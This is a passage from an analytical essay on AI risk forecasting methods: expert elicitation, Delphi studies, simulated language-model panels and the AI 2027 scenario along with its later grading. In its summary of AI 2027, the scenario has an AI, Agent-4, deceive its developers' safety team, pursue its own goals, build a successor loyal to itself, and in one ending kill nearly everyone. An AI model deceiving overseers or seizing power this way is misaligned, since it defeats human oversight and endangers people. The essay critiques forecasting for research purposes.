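SaferAI questioned its experts with the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and make a first estimate alone. They then discuss one another's estimates with a facilitator and make a second estimate, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. In the 2025 study, each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to make their stated confidence more accurate.

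IDEA gives up much of Delphi's protection against dominant members so that participants can clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and challenge one another's reasoning. It does not aim for consensus. In practice it is closer to the nominal groups in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment than to Delphi, because members of those groups also made private estimates before and after a discussion.

SaferAI's pilot study shows that discussion can make experts' estimates better or worse. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malware with AI's help if its chance without AI was 25 percent. One expert answered 75 percent for an AI that could solve only the easiest puzzle, then lowered the estimate to 30 percent after the discussion.

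However, the experts worked in two groups, and the groups' estimates moved further apart after they discussed a much harder puzzle. Three members of one group moved from 55, 40 and 60 percent to 60, 55 and 60. Two members of the other moved from 35 and 32 percent to 33 each. Estimates within each group became closer, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The higher group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable AI would help them a lot. The lower group thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen a narrow range of estimates and missed the other group's view.

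### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

For the full ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of the project, this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

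Some of the human answers look careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every task. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them, then repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. The uncertainty grows quickly as the factors are multiplied. Suppose each of four factors could plausibly be three times too high or too low. The product could then be about nine times too high or too low if the errors are independent, since they partly cancel, and 81 times if they all go the same way.

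SaferAI's published ranges for the ransomware model come from the language models. With the AI of late 2025, the middle 90 percent of the simulated results runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. With an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it runs from about $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human panel's estimates of how much AI would increase the damage were much higher than the language models' estimates, in some cases over ten times as high.

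Across the nine models, current AI raised the expected damage in seven and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and get in their way. But the falls also have a duller cause. For quantities, the researchers used a curve with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

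If the limits are 10 and 90 and the most likely value is 20, the average is 30. The simulated experts often replaced a lopsided range like this with a narrow, symmetric one. With limits of 10 and 30, the average falls to 20, so AI seems to have cut the damage by a third even though the most likely value is still 20.

### Should better experts count for more?

SaferAI gave every human expert the same weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed instead weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts give a low, a middle and a high figure for each question. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle figures 45 percent of the time, between the middle and high figures 45 percent of the time, and above the high figure 5 percent of the time.

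With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four regions. Suppose expert A has exactly those counts and expert B, who gives narrower ranges, has 2, 7, 8 and 3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, end up at least as far from the expected counts as the expert being scored. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

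| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.27 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1 | 0.54 |
| Share of the weight | 65% | 35% |
| Estimated chance that an attack succeeds | 20% | 60% |

The weighted estimate is 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 60 = 34 percent, compared with 40 percent with equal weights. The method penalizes overconfidence heavily. If B's pattern had been 4, 6, 5 and 5, B's calibration score would drop to about 0.001, and the panel's answer would be almost exactly A's 20 percent, however narrow B's ranges were.

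None of the AI risk studies described here weighted its experts in this way. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) came closest in *Scalable Delphi*, where they used language models to repeat a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that had used Cooke's method. They pooled the answers in Cooke's framework but weighted each panellist equally. In the one projection for which they compare the two weightings, the original study's performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one, so the extra work of weighting by performance may not always change the result much.

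Finding suitable test questions is probably the main obstacle. Cybersecurity experts could estimate last year's ransom payments or the next model's benchmark score. Skill at this might well help them forecast next year's cybercrime, but is much less likely to help with catastrophes decades away.

### Language models on the panel

A simulated panel costs very little, so researchers can make it as large as they like. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "experts", each a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. SaferAI used five characters played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its prompt, printed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), included the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so SaferAI used only one, which makes the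 exercise a survey rather than a Delphi.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. They also sometimes gave lower damage estimates for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said that the AI could solve the easier ones too.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels predicted an AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other systems. With the two leading models they tried, the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other systems' scores. However, most of the answers lay within the range of results the panel had seen. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the system outperformed all the others,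 and estimates of future AI risk involve that kind of extrapolation.

In a repeat of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed by 5 points on average from those of the human group with the higher estimates. The two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17 points, so the model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

When a question turns out to be unclear, researchers can reword it and rerun a simulated panel quickly. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, the briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom and that the ransom paid is $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but most of the simulated panellists started from 30 percent of that, $165,000. The researchers found the mistake in the panellists' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Doing the same with busy human experts could have taken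 weeks.

#### Why fifty copies are not fifty experts

Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence because the copies share most of their errors. Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points when the same model played different characters, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same character. After feedback, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

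If a model's answers are typically 10 points out because of what it learned in training, and each character adds an independent error of 2 points, the typical error of an average over *n* characters is:

√(10² + 2²/*n*)

The error is 10.04 points for five characters and 10.00 for fifty, so the larger panel looks more authoritative but is barely more accurate. Human experts share errors too, as Dalkey's students did, but they have had different careers and read different things. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly recommend judging uncertainty from the first round's spread and the differences between models.

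Simulated groups may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to replay 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent a real participant's first answer. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, which makes a fair comparison difficult. After adjusting for this, the AI groups still reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and agreement did not track accuracy.

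Researchers also cannot easily find out what a model has learned from its training data, as *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) points out. A model trained on a human panel's report may repeat it. Lorenz and Fritz reduced this risk in their cybersecurity comparisons by choosing studies published after the models' training cutoff.

### Ranking 24 risks

Other organisers use Delphi to decide which AI risks deserve attention first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds the experts saw the distribution of answers and one another's anonymous reasons, as in a classical Delphi.

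The experts in the study mostly reached a consensus that users and the public are highly vulnerable to the risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI bear much of the responsibility for dealing with them. The organisers declared a consensus when at least 90 percent of the ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it.

The experts agreed much less about which risks matter most. When each named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

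Each expert estimated probabilities by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030. The organisers did not apply any consensus rule to these probabilities, and the published figures are averages. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe if companies and governments did nothing new at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

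These figures are far above the 0.35 percent chance that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

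The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and people who worry about a risk may be more likely to study it. If 18 catastrophes each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. Asking would have been useful, because some experts might have lowered their separate estimates after seeing what they implied together.

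A ranking can be sound even if the probabilities are not. An expert who gives three risks 20, 10 and 5 percent and one who gives them 2, 1 and 0.5 percent agree completely about priorities. That agreement is enough for a company deciding where to start, but a regulator deciding whether a risk is tolerable also needs to know which expert is right about the level. Saeri and colleagues' argument that probabilities above 10 percent would be intolerable under many risk frameworks is therefore less well supported than a ranking would be.

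Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent. The study did not rank safeguards, and each expert had to imagine what those efforts were. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi on which safeguards would work and how practical they are, which would be more useful to someone deciding what to fund.

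### Are rough numbers better than none?

SaferAI argues for rough numbers mainly from the history of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first study to systematically estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the Commission withdrew its support for parts of it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults rather than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* adds that engineers had to write down their assumptions to produce the numbers, and that regulators could later use the numbers to set explicit limits.

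The comparison is fair on openness. Anyone who thinks there are 50 ransomware groups of this kind, not 10, can change the figure and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a verdict of "high risk". But pumps and valves have failure records and, unlike criminals, do not change their behaviour in response to safety measures. SaferAI's models also hold defences constant as AI improves, and SaferAI had not yet tested the models against real incidents when it published the summary.

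In the comments on that summary, one critic argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate. More criminals will attack if attacks become profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses mount. An expert can allow for these reactions when estimating the total, but a chain of separate estimates leaves them out. The critic also warned against the easy agreement that narrow questions produce. Experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement.

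SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It admitted it did not know whether narrow questions are still better once the answers are multiplied together. Both positions are reasonable, and an organiser can combine the methods by asking for the total first and then the steps, and having each expert explain any large difference between the two results.

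Better models can also include some of what SaferAI left out. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for example, separates attackers' willingness to act from their ability. Experiments can replace some of the guesses. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) studied how much AI helps people with such tasks. These experiments can only measure AI that already exists, so forecasts about later systems will still depend on judgment.

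False precision is a danger even when authors are careful. Murray and colleagues say that nobody should base decisions on their exact figures, but people treated the answers from Bell Canada's panels as policy despite the company's disclaimers. A single figure of $102 million is easier to remember than a range whose highest value is 200 times its lowest.

For cybercrime, at least, researchers could test the two approaches against each other fairly soon. In its mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel directly about financial losses from cybercrime, and for many of the survey's questions it had panellists assume a particular pace of AI progress. If SaferAI built a step-by-step estimate of the same losses, researchers could compare both estimates with the recorded figures within a few years, although those figures are uncertain, partly because victims often keep attacks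 secret.

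## AI 2027: a dated story about the coming of superintelligence

The panels in the SaferAI and Saeri studies gave numerical estimates for separate risks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story, with dates and quantities, in which AI overtakes people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", whereas Kahn had insisted that his scenarios were not predictions.

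The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the story. Eli Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's text in a livelier style.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

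The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. In 2025 its agents can order a meal or write a program, but they often fail. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, because faster research will bring better AI, which will speed up research further.

In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it in February. In March, Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", which AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole. Agent-5 follows in November, and its 400,000 copies work together as "a near-perfect hive mind" (quoted in Second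 Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*).

The argument depends most on the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4. A commenter on Interconnects, who finds the story aggressive but plausible, reasons that once superhuman coders exist, people working without AI might need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If AI made that research ten times faster, five years would shrink to six months, roughly the gap in the story. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and faster coding does not shorten the wait. The story's figures for the pace of research include this waiting time, so they depend on AI also getting much more out of each experiment.

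In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving the team and pursuing its own goals. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By 2030 robots can run the economy, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group of politicians and businesspeople controls the most powerful technology in history.

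Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. It is less of a forecast than the race ending because they chose its result in advance.

### How the authors wrote it

The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, asked what would probably happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warned that the part after 2026 was much less certain, because AI's effect on AI research would start to compound. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

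About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. Participants acted as governments, companies and AIs and played through a crisis, much as in RAND's war games. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI policy and dozens in AI engineering. Unlike in a Delphi study, the authors decided which comments to accept, and readers cannot see how far the commenters disagreed.

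The website also includes research supplements, among them models of when superhuman coders will arrive and how quickly superintelligence will follow. The main timeline model extends the trend in what METR calls an AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the longest software tasks the AI can complete. The story was almost finished when METR published its measurements, so its dates were not simply taken from the model.

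### What 2026 Looks Like

The story got attention partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI year by year. It correctly predicted models that reason step by step before they answer, systems that perform better when they compute for longer, American limits on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million.

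In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander lists the main errors in Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo expected the export limits in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that did not appear. For 2026, he expected assistants that combined the knowledge of language models with the ability of game-playing programs to pursue a goal, which fairly describes current agents.

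This is a much better record than RAND's 1964 panels had on computers. But it comes from only one document, and most of its successes follow from one correct belief, that language models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. People also heard of the document because it did well, and nobody has counted the forecasts from 2021 that failed. Nothing in it tested AI 2027's central claim, that AI will soon automate AI research.

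### The authors grade themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the story with events. For each quantity, it estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story. In the story, for example, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and $500 billion in October, so reality moved at about a third of the story's speed on this measure.

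Overall, the authors put progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. They used this to move the later dates. The story has 21 months between publication and the start of 2027, when the final acceleration begins:

21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

This moves the start to about December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors preferred mid-2028.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which matters less than what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, but another careful grader could have reported 84 percent.

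Second Thoughts objected that the figure most relevant to the story was far worse. By the AI 2027 team's own estimate, AI's speed-up of AI research was increasing at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. But much of this gap arose because the team had concluded that it overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as the speed-up assumed at the start of the story.

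The time horizon is hard to grade for a different reason, which is that it can be compared with two forecasts. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the graph in 2025 would have to use the lower figure.

The authors judged most of the story's descriptions of events to be on schedule. They admitted that some of these were very easy to predict. For example, when the story came out, companies were already writing documents that set out how their models should behave.

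In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the story had been clearly too optimistic, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

### Other people's grades

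Independent graders disagreed even about the first few months. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) checked the predictions in July 2025, when about 13 percent of the story's two years had passed, and found that agents were behind. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that events were only about a month behind the story, and noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

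An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from the story. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's owner put the share that was confirmed, ahead or on track at 51 percent. Excluding the emerging and not-yet-testable predictions would raise it to 87 percent (27 of 31). Neither percentage means much unless we know how many of the 53 an ordinary well-informed person would also have predicted, the same problem that makes Kahn and Wiener's list hard to score.

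FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had more reason than most to be critical, because its forecasters had helped with the original timeline work and had given the latest dates. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the company wrote that many parts of the story, which had once seemed far-fetched, now looked "scarily close" to events. It moved its own median for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

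Some of FutureSearch's parallels between the story and real events are loose. In the story, the government sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models. Both involve politics and AI safety, but the government in the story grows closer to the leading company, while the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off. OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, fits the story better.

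### What came early and what came late

| Development | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| AI close to the best human hackers | Early 2027 | April 2026 |
| Leading company keeps its best model from the public | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
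| Score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Not reached in 2025 |
| China begins merging its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The first two rows concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to FutureSearch, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations. The story also correctly predicted that the hacking skill would be a by-product of training in coding and reasoning. Unlike OpenBrain, which hides what its model can do in the story, Anthropic published an evaluation.

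The tracker's owner concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. That conclusion depends partly on what is labeled a risk, since finding thousands of software flaws is also a capability. The discovery of so many flaws suggests that the coding benchmarks had stopped measuring what mattered.

The errors about China and OpenBrain's lead affect the plot more than a missed benchmark does. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objected that the main American companies were much closer together than the story assumed, and the AI 2027 team later agreed when it graded the scenario. The story's climax depends on OpenBrain's lead, because a few executives and officials at one company make the crucial decision. If three companies are within two months of each other, one that pauses hands the lead to another American company, and a single committee can't slow AI development.

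As far as the authors could tell, China's leaders had not begun to combine the country's AI projects by August 2026. But they found that Chinese models were about four months behind by one measure, close to the six months in the story.

### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the final acceleration moved from 2027 to 2028 before the story came out. By January 2026, his median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

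The dates then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median was now mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

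The biggest change followed a visit to Anthropic by METR's researchers. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

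2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. On the central figure, reality was five months ahead of the story. All the forecasters in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A company forced to choose would keep such a system over its human researchers. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo had not expected even the automated coder, an easier milestone, until late 2029.

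This update warrants caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' own model had also failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. If the model failed because it was wrong about how AI progress works, and not just because an unlikely outcome occurred, choosing its most extreme runs does not fix it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

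Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a more basic objection. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think it will then need data from the rest of the world, which it can only collect slowly. METR's measurement of the speed of AI research gives them no reason to change their minds about that. Tadepalli also thought that Anthropic's growing supply of chips for experiments probably explained part of the speed-up.

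### A model that hardly noticed its starting point

In June 2025 a critic examined the code and assumptions of the original timeline model in detail. Much of the argument concerned a version in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, even infinitely many doublings take only:

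*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

If *T* is 5 months and a superhuman coder is 16 doublings away, the model predicts that the coder will arrive in about 41 months. If today's AI could manage only tasks a thousand times shorter, the coder would be 26 doublings away, and the model would predict about 47 months. That is only six months more, whereas ordinary exponential growth would add 50. The forecast therefore barely depends on AI's starting ability, which METR measured, and comes mostly from the assumption that doublings speed up.

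Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and thought there were good reasons to expect faster than exponential growth. The model's median was December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030 as his own because he expected the model to contain undiscovered errors.

The critic was right about the model, but the story did not depend on it as much as the website's long supplements suggest. Later developments also make it hard to say which side the evidence favours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, replaced the old model in December with one that put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If METR's estimate is right, the flawed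 model was closer on that speedup than its replacement.

### The power of a good story

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, just as ten steps that are each likely are unlikely to all happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the story's authors, said that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses that others can dispute. This is close to Kahn's case for scenarios, and events have supported it to some extent. Graders could find the errors about China and OpenBrain's lead because the story was specific about them.

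It does not answer the worry about how readers form beliefs. Alexander's job was to make the text engaging, and the experiments with forecasters in Istanbul suggest that a causal story can raise people's estimates without giving them new evidence. AI 2027 could have reduced this effect by printing its writers' probability of superintelligence by the end of 2027 next to the title.

Many readers thought the authors expected superintelligence by 2027. Alexander had explained on his blog that AI 2027 was a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile, and that the team had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

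The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 48 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75 percent chance that it arrives after 2027 or never. Writing a story one likely step at a time adds to the problem. At each step, the most likely outcome may be that things go to plan, so the story contains hardly any delays, even though some delay is very likely over several years.

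The second ending does little to help, because both endings follow the same path until the autumn of 2027. A reader who doubts that AI will be automating AI research by then has no alternative future to compare with this one.

### Could the story make itself come true?

Some critics fear that the story could encourage the race it warns against. An official who reads that China will steal the leading model and race ahead may conclude that America has to race too. Gordon and Helmer's equation for published forecasts applies here, but as with their war forecasts, nobody knows how strongly governments would react.

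Another version of the worry is that AI models learn from internet text, including stories about treacherous AI, and might imitate the behavior in those stories. The AI Futures Project responded in July 2025 with a post called *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. This is the more manageable of the two problems because AI companies choose what their models learn from and could leave such stories out.

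The AI 2027 group clearly wants its forecast to help prevent what it predicts. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments or companies do slow down and superintelligence arrives later than forecast, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.

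### AI as normal technology

In the same month as the story, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that after a capability is invented, companies still have to build useful products, and people, organisations and laws have to adapt, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubted that greater intelligence would automatically give an AI power over people, who can limit what it is allowed to do.

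The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two sides disagree most about whether slow adoption matters before superintelligence arrives. The story's crucial step takes place inside an AI company, where the people who build a tool can use it the same day, whereas hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around one. METR's findings fit the story on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for what happens after that step. In the story, AI transforms most of the economy by about 2029, which requires factories, robots, permits and customers, none of which an AI company controls.

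### Testing policies with stories

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, proposed a new use for scenarios. It argued that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. The story for an international treaty, for instance, would have to show who signs first, how inspectors find hidden data centres and what happens when someone cheats. If the story works only with a miracle, the proposal needs more work. Wack's team at Shell had used the same test to challenge the forecast of endless growth in oil.

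The test is good at exposing gaps, but a writer who wants a policy to succeed can usually find a story in which it does. The test would be harder to pass if opponents also wrote a story in which the policy fails, and supporters had to say which events in that story they thought unlikely.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a course of action, whereas AI 2027 only described one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the new plan calls for countries to delay superintelligence until 2040.

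Others have used the group's model of the final acceleration to test policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months in the group's model, because researchers continue to use the previous system, which is nearly as good. This explanation is more reliable than the exact figure, since events had differed from the predictions of an earlier version of the group's model only weeks before.

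### Situational Awareness and sets of futures

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which reached a similar conclusion more by argument than by story. He expected computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold increase every year. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

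A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions. It rated three as on track, including the growth in computing and the enormous investment in data centres, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that openly available models would fade away. Chinese open models were instead about 3 to 6 months behind the best private ones, though one commenter thought that gap too large to call the prediction a clear miss. This prediction is especially important because Aschenbrenner wanted America to guard its models and algorithms as state secrets, and secrecy helps much less if competitors catch up within months.

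RAND and several governments have instead produced sets of scenarios. The eight futures in a 2025 RAND report differ in how centralised the development of artificial general intelligence is and which countries gain power from it. Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from highly capable, hard-to-control AI to AI that disappoints its users. These sets don't encourage readers to fix on one date, and a ministry can use them to check whether a policy would still make sense if AI progress stalled.

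Britain's five scenarios for 2030 are much harder to grade, because one of them will probably resemble what happens, as one of Shell's three courses for the oil price did in 1973. Their writers could fix this by giving each scenario a probability and listing a few measurable signs that would distinguish it from the others.
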